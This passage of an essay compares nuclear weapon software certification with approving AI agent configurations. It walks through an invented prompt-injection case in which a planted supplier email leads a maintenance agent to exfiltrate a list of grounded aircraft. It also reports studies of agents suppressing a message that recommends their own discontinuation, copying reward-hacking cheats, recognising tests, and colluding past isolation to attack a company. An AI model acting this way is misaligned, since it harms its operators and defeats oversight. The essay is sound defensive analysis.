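There appears to be no public report of a unit using uncertified equipment with nuclear weapons, or of a wrong entry in the list. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because the list is closed to the public, deficiency reports go to the Air Force Safety Center, and the Defense Department has redacted much of what its inspectors have written about certification.

The published criticism concerns the tests that support a certification. An aircraft's monitor and control system, which connects the cockpit to the bomb, needs testing after certification because its wiring ages and mechanics modify the system. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Aircraft Monitor and Control System's Nuclear Certification* (2021) describes a yearly test for each aircraft type and a more thorough joint test with the Energy Department, normally held every five years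 and required within ten. The public version omits most of the findings but includes the recommendations. Inspectors asked the Air Force to adopt an annual schedule that complied with the joint requirements. They also asked the two departments to review whether they had tested enough aircraft, often enough, to ensure the safety of the systems then in service, which suggests that the answer was unclear. The Air Force agreed with the recommendations but said it could not order the Energy Department to take part.

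The DOE Office of Inspector General (2020) found in its *Inspection Report* that disagreements with the Air Force had affected how the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration oversaw the tests. It also found "fundamental inconsistencies" between the documents that govern the joint group in charge of the system. If testing falls behind, an aircraft's entry can still correctly show "Nuclear", even though the certification rests on old evidence.

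An entry could also be wrong from the start. Inspector General Robert Storch warned that the vague guidance on independent software checks put the Air Force at risk of "incorrectly certifying" aircraft, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. His inspectors did not report that it had done so.

Other nuclear records have had plainer errors. *Audit Finds Sloppy Oversight of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) reports that the weapons laboratories had neglected the original configuration records of their weapons for decades. The auditors also found that Los Alamos National Laboratory had used parts for the W-76 that did not match the design specifications. The Secretary of Defense appointed the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management in 2008, after the Air Force mistakenly shipped missile components to Taiwan in 2006 and transferred weapons without authorization in 2007. Investigators blamed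 the incidents on a decline in expertise and discipline in the service's nuclear work.

A later audit of an Air Force inventory of intercontinental missiles found 79 listed at the wrong location, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. David Norquist, a Pentagon official, told a senator that the missiles were in the ground and had not moved, but acknowledged that the department should have accurate records of its missile motors.

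## Whether the parts of an agent can be approved separately

The Air Force does not let offices combine separately approved parts without further approval when the result is the most dangerous software in its nuclear weapon systems. An office that builds an agent would like to combine an approved model, scaffold and tools in this way, but the Air Force's reasons apply fairly well to agents too.

### The Air Force's three reasons

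Nuclear critical software is software that could cause an unauthorized signal to ready or release a weapon, or could block a command to make the weapon safe. In 2022 the Air Force added an attachment to its software manual about releasing software in small, frequent updates, as many commercial companies do. The Department of the Air Force states there that it is impossible to certify individual components of nuclear critical software, for three reasons:

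1. A review of one component does not cover its interactions with the other nuclear critical components.
2. Such a review also leaves out interactions with ordinary software, wherever the two kinds connect.
3. A component that raises no safety concern alone may be unsafe when it shares a processor or a section of memory with others.

To take some invented examples, two critical programs might each work as specified but use different codes for "safe". A map display, which is ordinary software, might send so many messages that a command to make the weapon safe arrives late. Even programs that exchange no messages can interfere with each other if one writes to memory the other is using, and a diagram of the connections between programs would not show that fault.

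An AI agent's closest equivalent to shared memory is the text that the scaffold passes to the model, because anything in that text may change how the model treats the rest. A tool that fetches weather reports has no connection to a tool that drafts orders, but a sentence in a weather report could affect the next order.

The Air Force therefore certifies only complete releases of nuclear critical software. A program office should not submit part of a release, or a release with a known nuclear safety problem, and promise to finish the work later.

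For AI agents, the case for approving whole configurations rests on two premises:

- Some hazards exist only in the combination of parts.
- An agent's behavior in one configuration does not reliably predict its behavior in another.

If these claims are true, approving each part separately does not amount to approving the whole. A person can often find a dangerous combination by reading a list of what the agent can do, but needs experiments to find out whether behavior carries over from one configuration to another.

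### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose the squadron makes three improvements to its maintenance-planning agent. In March it lets the agent read emails from suppliers, so that the agent can allow for late deliveries. In April it adds the repair records, which show which aircraft cannot fly and why, to help the agent put urgent jobs first. In May it lets the agent message addresses outside the base to chase missing parts. A different official approves each change, and each is reasonable.

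In June someone posing as a supplier sends an email containing an ordinary delivery notice, followed by an instruction to collect the list of grounded aircraft and send it to a certain address. The scheduler asks the agent to summarize the day's deliveries, and the scaffold includes the email in the model's input. The model returns a request to look up the repair records and then one to send a message, and the scaffold runs each in turn. The list leaves the base even though every step is within the agent's permissions.

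The software developer Simon Willison named this kind of attack prompt injection. It works because models follow instructions in text and cannot reliably tell who wrote them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown such thefts to be possible, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot.

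Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, but under supervision by a person or with some other reliable check. For the maintenance agent, the combinations would be as follows.

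| What the agent can do | What a hostile email could achieve |
|---|---|
| Read supplier emails and repair records, but not write to outside addresses | A misleading summary for the scheduler, while the records stay on the base |
| Read supplier emails and write to outside addresses, but not read repair records | False or annoying messages to suppliers, with no repair records to steal |
| Read repair records and write to outside addresses, but not read untrusted text | Nothing, because the email never reaches the model |
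| All three | Theft of the list of grounded aircraft |

Keeping out untrusted text is harder than it may seem. Blocking supplier emails would not be enough if outsiders could also write in the remarks field of the parts database. Even an agent that reads only trusted text could send the repair records to the wrong person by mistake.

Meta's rule is broader than Willison's warning, which is about data theft. An agent that cannot send anything outside the base could still delete records or change orders, and Meta counts this as a danger too. Neither the rule nor the warning would have prevented the Amazon Web Services outage, which involved no attacker. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

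Counting tools is a poor way to find these combinations because a single tool may have all three properties. Willison's example is a tool that GitHub, a code-sharing site, offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents. It could read reports that anyone could file, read private code, and publish changes that others could see. More often, the danger comes from combining tools from different suppliers. The supplier of an email tool cannot know that an office will connect it to repair records, so even a careful review by the supplier could not settle whether the connection is safe.

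These cases show that some hazards exist only in the combination, but they support only a modest kind of whole-configuration approval. Suppose a reviewer draws the agent's permissions as arrows, with one from the repair records to the model and another from the model to outside addresses. Neither arrow alone takes the records out of the base, but together they form a path. A simple program could search a complete diagram for such paths in seconds, without running the agent. The reviewer therefore needs the full list of permissions but may not need to test the full agent.

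### Changes in ability between scaffolds

An agent's permissions determine which actions are available to it, and testing is the usual way to learn which of them it will take. The value of approving a model separately depends on whether its test results in one scaffold predict its results in another.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, using 21,730 agent runs on work such as coding, web navigation and customer service. On three benchmarks, it tested both a scaffold designed for the task and a general-purpose one. The specialized scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce scientific results from a paper's code and data, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs.

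No scaffold was best for every model. On a web navigation benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A reviewer who found BrowserUse better in tests with Claude would have been wrong to recommend it for an OpenAI model.

The researchers also found a failure that neither part would have produced alone, caused by two instructions that were each sensible but conflicted. One benchmark required agents to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, while the scaffold required them to return an answer but mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the scoring program counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

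In December 2025, Nicholas Carlini told the leaderboard team that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, than with CORE-Agent, the team's standard one. The team checked the result and published it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The scores below come from that post and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page.

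| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of these four models with CORE-Agent and the worst with Claude Code. Someone who chose a model from the left-hand column and then installed it in Claude Code would have chosen the wrong one. The team later raised Opus 4.5's score further, to 95%, by correcting grading errors, not by changing the scaffold.

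The leaderboard team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled, so one scaffold could be used to compare many models. That assumption failed, and the team was not sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, approving scaffolds separately would be harder to justify, since a scaffold that worked well with last year's model might hold back this year's.

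METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI models, found much less difference. Its measure, the time horizon, is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a very simple loop. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, with GPT-5 in Triframe, in which extra copies of the model suggest and rate each action before the agent takes it.

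Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to compare the scaffolds, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code hardly changed its result.

So moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code nearly doubled its score in one comparison and made no measurable difference in another. The two comparisons used different tasks and tested Claude Code against different scaffolds. Perhaps the model worked better with METR's simple loop than with CORE-Agent. METR's finding is good evidence that switching between competent scaffolds often has little effect on average ability. But before relying on it, an approver would have to find out whether a particular scaffold is competent with a particular model.

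An agent's average score may also stay the same while its mistakes change. METR noticed that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck rigidly to a plan. In one run, it identified its solution as poor only at the last of four steps, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it used most of its limited queries on a script that did not print the answers. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. These are impressions from individual runs, not measured rates, but for an agent that orders parts, the kind of mistake could matter more than the average score. Kapoor and colleagues similarly noted that a benchmark gives a web agent zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a credit card number.

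Evidence that a model can do something dangerous is more reusable across scaffolds than evidence that it can't. If a model builds a working cyberattack in one scaffold, every office that uses the model has learned something about it. If the model fails, the scaffold may have been at fault, and the model might succeed in a better one. An approval that depends on a model's inability to do something may therefore not hold when the scaffold changes.

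### Changes in conduct between scaffolds and instructions

An approver would want to know about an agent's honesty and obedience as well as its ability. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models the same safety questions, first directly and then through three scaffolds. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop with a few simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticized each answer before the first copy finalized it. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, answered them separately and combined the results. The study scored 60,112 answers for bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

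The average results support approving models separately. The loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent, but map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

But the averages hide large changes in opposite directions. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same sycophancy questions. An approver who knew only the average effect of map-reduce would have expected Llama 4 to score slightly lower. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

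Some of this effect probably comes from the test rather than the models' behavior. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question, so the copies of the model working on the pieces were answering an open question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed most safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. This weakens the claim that map-reduce made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic. It doesn't strengthen the case for approving models separately, because real agents seldom work through multiple-choice questions, and scores from such questions may be a poor guide to how those agents behave.

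Gringras tested answers, but the danger from agents lies mostly in their actions. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied actions in 11 simulated workplaces. In one of them, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, counted suppression and similar acts as "unsanctioned behavior". They independently varied 12 features of the instructions and surroundings and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

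To separate the effects, they fitted a formula to the results. It puts the odds of unsanctioned behavior at

exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂),

where *b* is a baseline for a given model and workplace, and each *c* is the contribution of one feature. Each feature thus multiplies the odds by some amount. A rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as a rise from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds.

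The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with what people wanted, telling the model not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. An office can change most of these by editing a few lines of the scaffold's instructions. A reviewer who approved the model under one set of instructions would have little basis for predicting how often it would misbehave under another.

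It was sometimes easy to predict whether a change would increase or decrease unsanctioned behavior. Goals and goal conflicts increased it in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect. Other changes had less consistent effects. Adding irrelevant material to the workplace made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models less, and made almost no difference to Google's. The formula also has no terms for interactions among the features, so the study could not show whether two harmless changes become harmful together, which matters most to an argument about combinations.

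In the first versions of these tests, the researchers usually saw no unsanctioned behavior, and they modified the workplaces until some appeared. Some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, noted that they were probably in a test. The measured rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would misbehave. But the early results should worry an approver, because an agent that shows no misconduct in a test may misbehave after a few changes to its surroundings.

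Simulated tests can also leave out an agent's actual tools. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for scheming (an agent's covert pursuit of aims that its users would reject), uses the language model GPT-4o to simulate the output of each tool. This keeps the conditions the same for every agent and avoids failures when an online service changes. But if used for certification, it would miss faults in how the scaffold handles the actual tools' output.

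### Whether other agents belong to the configuration

An agent may also read what other agents write. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this affects cheating. Agents had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, and correct code could not pass it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

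When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which listed their teammates' earlier code and labeled it accepted or rejected. With the same model weights, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the explanation is a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no teammate's work to copy. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of agents in teams with an empty file, 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence did not permit cheating, and a reviewer might well have approved it as a harmless description of the process.

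Rejecting the cheats did not solve the problem. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat still cheated. The cheat they saw was almost always marked as rejected in the file. An inspector who looked only at the reviewer would have rated its performance as excellent. Removing rejected code from the file might have worked better, although Vaid found that seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat.

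Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating when honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating evidently depends on the task as well as on the connections between agents.

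Some models were much more consistent than others. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule throughout and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This is the most encouraging result for approving models separately, because it suggests that training can make good conduct carry over. But the evidence comes from one kind of task, and Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, in a different setting, found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

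The scaffold's design also mattered. Some agents saw an accepted cheat and then, in the same conversation, got a new problem with an empty file. Of these, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An approval covering several linked agents would therefore need to record whether an agent keeps its whole conversation or only its notes.

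Other agents belong to the configuration if the agent can read what they write, because they are then part of its operating environment. Nobody can list every message they will send, but an approver could list which agents may write to the agent and through which channels, and could treat their output with the same suspicion as a supplier's email. If the squadron tested its agent alone and later connected it to a supply office's agent, the earlier tests would no longer match the agent's operating conditions.

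Listing the channels is only useful if the list is complete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared service that was not designed to keep users apart. About 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By working together, the agents reached some goals that none could have reached alone.

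The agents needed the shared service for ordinary work, so a reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately would have found nothing odd. The reviewer would have had to ask which other agents were using it at the same time. Isolation depended on the whole arrangement, so someone needed to test the arrangement as a whole.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

The experiments above mostly measure behavior, but there is a good case for relying on behavior as little as possible. If a computer has no connection to the outside world, an agent on it cannot email the repair records to a stranger, no matter which model it uses, what its instructions say, or how many of its teammates cheat. An engineer can check once that the computer is disconnected, and that check covers every agent that runs on it. The same goes for an account with read-only access to a database.

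Such limits also protect better than attempts to make the model resist attacks. Willison is scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of prompt injections. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. According to Willison, the makers of the vulnerable products he listed usually fixed them by closing the route through which stolen data could leave. Meta similarly writes that following its rule reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically". Testing a whole configuration takes a lot of work and gives only statistical assurance. An approver with limited staff might do more good by checking a few strong limits than by examining every agent at length.

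The Air Force accepts a version of this argument, in the same attachment that rules out certifying components. Ordinary software in a nuclear weapon system may receive frequent updates without a new certification each time, provided the design protects the nuclear critical software from it. The Department of the Air Force sets out how:

- The critical software runs on a separate processor, or in a section of memory that the operating system keeps apart.
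- It accepts no data or commands from the frequently updated software.
- It sends out status information automatically, over a one-way link, and never in response to a request.
- Any critical signals that leave its immediate control are encrypted, and outside software has no means to decrypt them.

Under the rules, a link does not count as one-way if a controller manages its traffic, because a change to the outside software could change how the link behaves. Independent verifiers must review the design and the process for releasing updates. Automated tests must then run on every release, focusing on the connections and any hardware that both kinds of software share.

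The Air Force thus certifies the critical part as a whole and allows more freedom outside it, though it must still examine the entire system once to establish that the separation works. An approver could similarly certify a gateway that all of an agent's outside messages must pass through, and offices could then change their models and instructions behind it. If the gateway allowed messages only to the squadron and the supply office, a new tool behind it could not send messages to anyone else unless it had its own outside connection. Someone would need to check each configuration for such a connection, but this is much less work than testing the agent's behavior again.

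Whether a limit carries over in this way depends on three conditions. The agent must be unable to change the limit, so an instruction in its own text or a setting its account can edit does not qualify. The limit must cover every route to the thing it forbids, including routes through shared services and other agents. The new configuration must also keep the surroundings the limit depends on. Applying these conditions to the maintenance agent gives the following results.

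| Property | Can a separate approval carry over? |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach outside addresses | Yes, if every route out passes through the approved gateway |
| The agent's account cannot submit orders | Yes, unless the agent gets a second account or can ask another agent to submit them |
| The agent stops after 20 steps | Yes for a single request, but not for its total work if it can start new requests |
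| Repair records cannot reach outsiders | Only after a check of all the permissions together |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Not reliably, since a better scaffold may bring the ability out |
| The agent ignores instructions in a supplier's email | No, since instructions, tools and surrounding text may all affect this |
| The agent follows rules when it works with others | No, since the other agents' conduct may affect it |

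The properties that carry over mostly concern what the agent cannot do, which leaves out much of what the squadron wants to know. An agent behind a perfect gateway can still order the wrong pump, overlook a safety notice or give the scheduler a false summary. The squadron could remove these risks by taking away more permissions, but the agent would eventually have too few to be useful, so the owner of a useful agent has to rely on its behavior for something.

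When an agent's orders need human approval, software can guarantee that no order goes out until the scheduler clicks a button, whichever model the agent uses. It cannot guarantee that the scheduler reads the order. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. If a new model drafted 200 orders a day where the old one drafted 10, the button would still work, but the scheduler would probably check each order less carefully. An approver can therefore reuse an earlier test of the button, but needs to watch the scheduler work with the new agent to judge how carefully they check orders.

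Even a well-designed separation may need to be reviewed again. The Air Force Safety Center reserves the right to require that unchanged nuclear critical software be verified again if enough changes have accumulated in the ordinary software around it.

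## Whether a language model could pass the rules for nuclear weapon software

The Air Force lets ordinary software in a nuclear weapon system change often if the design isolates it from the nuclear critical part. A language model inside the critical part would have to meet the same rules as the code that releases a bomb. Applying those rules to a model is a thought experiment, not a proposal to put one in a weapon. It helps show which parts of the nuclear method depend on people being able to read a program. Those parts would be the hardest to copy for AI agents.

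### Critical signals

The strictest rules apply to software that can affect a critical signal. The Department of the Air Force defines a critical signal as an action or message that intentionally helps activate a function that readies a nuclear weapon, or disable one for safety. Examples are the code that authorizes a weapon's use, the command that releases it from the aircraft, and the command that makes it safe. Most critical signals start with "human intent", an action by an authorized person, such as pressing a button. The program office must trace each signal from that action to the function it activates and list every component on the way.

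Some components on this path are not nuclear critical. For example, a converter that passes on an encrypted message it cannot read has no effect on safety. A component is critical if it can interpret the signal or change it in a harmful way that the receiver could not detect. A language model that read a command and wrote its own version would be critical.

The rules make it easier to stop a weapon than to use one. Release or launch requires two distinct human actions, but a single action must be enough to withdraw consent. The Air Force also tells designers to avoid any system that readies a weapon unless somebody intervenes. The same advice would suit the maintenance-planning agent, whose nearest equivalent to a critical signal is submitting an order. It would be a mistake to let the agent submit any draft the scheduler hadn't objected to within an hour.

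A model could influence a nuclear mission without meeting any of these rules. Aircraft mission planning software does not need nuclear safety design certification, because the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. If the planning software contained a language model, the operator would be responsible under this manual for catching the model's mistakes. The scheduler has the same responsibility for the maintenance agent, and both the operator and the scheduler may approve something without reading it carefully.

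### The two independent analyses

The Air Force Safety Center can require either of two independent analyses of nuclear software. The Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation checks that the software meets the safety requirements. It is the usual choice for components that carry targeting data, many navigation components, and much test equipment.

The Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis is stricter. It applies to software that initiates, affects or validates a critical signal, or that shares memory with software that affects one. Verifiers must also show that the software performs only authorized functions, when it has authorization, "and nothing else". They look for sabotage as well as mistakes.

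For both analyses, the Department of the Air Force keeps verifiers and developers apart. They must not work for the same company. If both work for the government, they must not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. The development team must not hire a former verifier for at least three years. Verifiers sign nondisclosure agreements and assemble their own tools. They keep their test plans secret and must not reveal which procedure found a fault they report, because a developer who knew the tests could write software that passed them and misbehaved elsewhere. They report apparent sabotage directly to the Safety Center.

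### How a model would do on each clause

A large language model would clearly fail two of the six requirements below. Whether it met the other four would depend on how people built, ran and tested it.

| Requirement | Result for a language model |
|---|---|
| Verifiers can read and audit all the source code | Fails, because nobody can read the weights as a program |
| The software performs authorized functions "and nothing else" | Fails, because no current method can show this for a large model |
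| Independent verifiers hide their tests from the developer | Could pass, though the model may recognize a test |
| The software runs the same way every time, without just-in-time compilation | Could pass with careful engineering |
| The software cannot modify its own instructions | Could pass with fixed weights, but many agents would fail |
| No general-purpose computer affects critical signals | Fails on an ordinary server, but may fall outside the clause on dedicated hardware |

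### Reading the source code

Verifiers must evaluate a program's source code, which should be intelligible and easy to audit even if another program generated it. They can use design documents, but not as their only evidence. The program that runs a language model might pass, because it mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and an experienced engineer could follow it.

A language model's behavior comes mainly from its weights. Under the Air Force's rules, data files count as software, so the developer could not leave the weights out of the review. But an auditor who read the weights, which are billions of numbers, would learn almost nothing about how the model would respond to a request.

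People can read the training program and the training text, which the developer might argue are the real source. But there is far too much text for anyone to review, and reading it would not reveal which habits the model had acquired. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

The closest thing to source review is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. One common method splits the network's internal activity into "features". An AI model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common, such as being Python code that handles files. Another model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and researchers trust the description more if the predictions are accurate.

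An auditor can read descriptions of a model's features, but another model writes them. Barez and colleagues warn that a systematic error in the explaining model can affect every description, and suggest that human experts check a random sample, perhaps 5%. They also list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems. A nuclear verifier needs a full account of the software, and nobody can yet give one for a large model.

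Two leading interpretability teams have turned to more immediate goals. Google DeepMind's team moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" during 2025, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully, but now concentrates more on monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behavior, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Such work could help an investigator explain why an agent went wrong, but the source-review clause requires much more.

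Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can't be treated as readable source code, because the answer doesn't always follow from it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models on cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check. The final answer still had a substantial chance of failing the check in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. Reading the reasoning may also become less informative, since Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

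### Authorized functions "and nothing else"

To meet the "nothing else" requirement, verifiers must show that unwanted behavior is absent. For a conventional program, they can read every branch of the code and look for anything that should not be there. The Air Force also bans unused code, and its preferred check is to run tests until every statement has run. This check would be almost useless for a language model. Any single request runs most of the program's statements, so a tester could reach nearly full coverage in minutes while trying only a few of the model's possible behaviors.

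Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a property for every input in a stated range. Researchers have applied it to small networks, but *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that the guarantees for large language models cover the software around the model, a distribution of prompts, a set of tests or a record of actions, but not the network's worst-case behavior. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes the models' black-box nature as a fundamental challenge for certification.

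Wadhwa and colleagues have made some of the best progress, with a program that calculates firm limits on how likely a model is to give an acceptable reply to a prompt. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these. The program builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and applies a fixed test to each reply it completes. Let *A* be the total probability of the replies that have passed, and *U* the total probability of those still undecided. The true probability *P* of an acceptable reply then satisfies

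*A* ≤ *P* ≤ *A* + *U*.

If the replies that have passed have a total probability of 0.80, those that have failed 0.05, and those still undecided 0.15, then *P* must lie between 0.80 and 0.95. These limits are certain, unlike an estimate from a sample of replies, and they tighten as the program resolves more of the tree.

The researchers tried this on five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. They called a prompt "safe" if an acceptable reply had a probability of at least 90%, and "risky" if it had less. On a task that checked for insecure code, they found 155 prompts risky and 25 safe for Llama 3.3, the largest model, and could not classify the other 120. Each prompt took about two minutes.

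It is impressive that this works on models of such size, but it falls far short of proving "nothing else". Each result covers one prompt and a reply of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and is only as reliable as the test used to judge whether a reply is acceptable. Even a "safe" prompt may produce an unacceptable reply one time in ten. The maintenance agent may read thousands of tokens of emails and database entries over 20 steps, and the method needs more computation as replies get longer.

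Asking the model about its intentions doesn't help either. Barez and colleagues conclude that a model's reports about itself cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives or deceptive reasoning. Its explanations may be plausible but false, or may change with the wording of the question.

The program office could ask for a deviation from the clause. It would then have to estimate the likelihood of harm over the weapon system's lifetime, which is hard without knowing what else the model might do.

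### Clauses that a model could meet

The rule about hidden tests mostly concerns organizations, so an AI company and an independent laboratory could follow it. The laboratory would need its own copy of the weights, because the company could see the test prompts if it ran the model on its own servers. The laboratory would also have to rebuild the software and compare it bit for bit with the delivered version, which for a model could mean repeating the training.

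Even if the verifiers hide their tests from the developer, they still have to run them on the model, which may recognize them as tests, as some Claude 4.5 models did in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated workplaces. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses Anthropic's research on this "evaluation awareness" in one of those models. Nuclear verifiers already try to make their tests resemble real use, and this would matter even more for a language model.

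A language model could also meet the rules on reproducibility. The Air Force bans just-in-time compilation, which translates parts of a program into machine code while it runs, because the result can vary from one run to the next. It also bans random execution in software that cancels critical signals or sends the command to make a weapon safe. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, but a developer can make the program always choose the most probable one. Small differences might remain, because adding numbers in a different order can change how a computer rounds the result. Fixed hardware, a fixed order of calculation and compilation in advance should remove them. The manual recommends only Ada, C and C++ for new software, and programmers have already used C++ to run language models.

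However, reproducibility is less useful for a model than for conventional software. It guarantees the same reply to the same text, but the maintenance agent seldom receives exactly the same text twice. Engineers have to run a model on a new input to learn how it will respond, whereas they can often predict a conventional program's response from its source code.

The ban on self-modifying code is easy to meet with a language model alone but hard to meet with an agent. Generating text doesn't change the model's weights, and a developer could keep them in read-only memory. But an agent may be able to edit its own standing instructions or write a script and run it. Either would break the rule, because scripts and configuration files count as software.

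An agent's saved notes are harder to classify. In nuclear software, the processor can execute program code but not overwrite it, and can overwrite variables but not execute them. A language model has no such division, because instructions and data reach it as one stream of text. The maintenance agent's note about cracked pumps is data, but it may affect the next order as much as an instruction would. The squadron would probably need to clear the memory after each request or have a person approve every note to achieve the purpose of the clause.

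The ban on general-purpose computers applies to hardware. The Air Force allows them in limited roles, such as test equipment and checking security credentials, but not in components that affect critical signals, so a model on an ordinary server would fail. A model on a dedicated chip inside a larger device might fall outside the wording of the ban. But it would conflict with the rule that the lowest-level components that initiate or pass on critical signals must have a single purpose, because a language model can do many things.

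### Certifying a small checker

Both clear failures arise because nobody can read a model the way they can read a program. One response is to keep the model out of the critical part and certify a small checker that controls what the model's output can do. The Department of the Air Force suggests something similar for complicated conventional software. A small device sits between the main processor and the function that readies the weapon. It only monitors a regular "keep alive" message from the processor and deactivates all critical functions if the messages stop. Showing that this device works is much easier than proving that a whole operating system never fails.

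The keep-alive device protects against software that stops working, but an agent that orders the wrong pump is still running and would keep sending the keep-alive message. So a checker for an agent must examine what the agent is about to do.

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) proposes a general design for such checkers. Before acting, the agent submits a "trace" listing the steps it intends to take, with the tool calls, evidence and approvals for each. A separate checker compares the trace with a written policy and certifies it, rejects it or refers it to a person or a stronger checker. The system carries out only certified traces. If a tool then does something the trace did not include, the system must halt, undo the action or call for help before anything irreversible happens.

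Let *L* be the set of traces that the policy permits, and *C* the set that the checker certifies. The checker is sound if *C* lies within *L*, meaning that it never certifies a forbidden trace. The system carries out only traces in *C*, so if the checker is sound and the system's actions match the trace, everything the system does is permitted. This safety argument requires no assumptions about the model, so an office could use a model that nobody understands.

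Checking whole traces catches problems that checking single actions would miss. In the researchers' example, a policy allows five queries to a protected database within a certain period. An agent that makes six breaks the policy, even though each query is allowed on its own. The checker therefore has to keep a record of earlier actions.

Real checkers make mistakes, and the researchers give a formula for the share of proposed traces that would go ahead:

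*y* = 1 − *g* − *m* + *u*,

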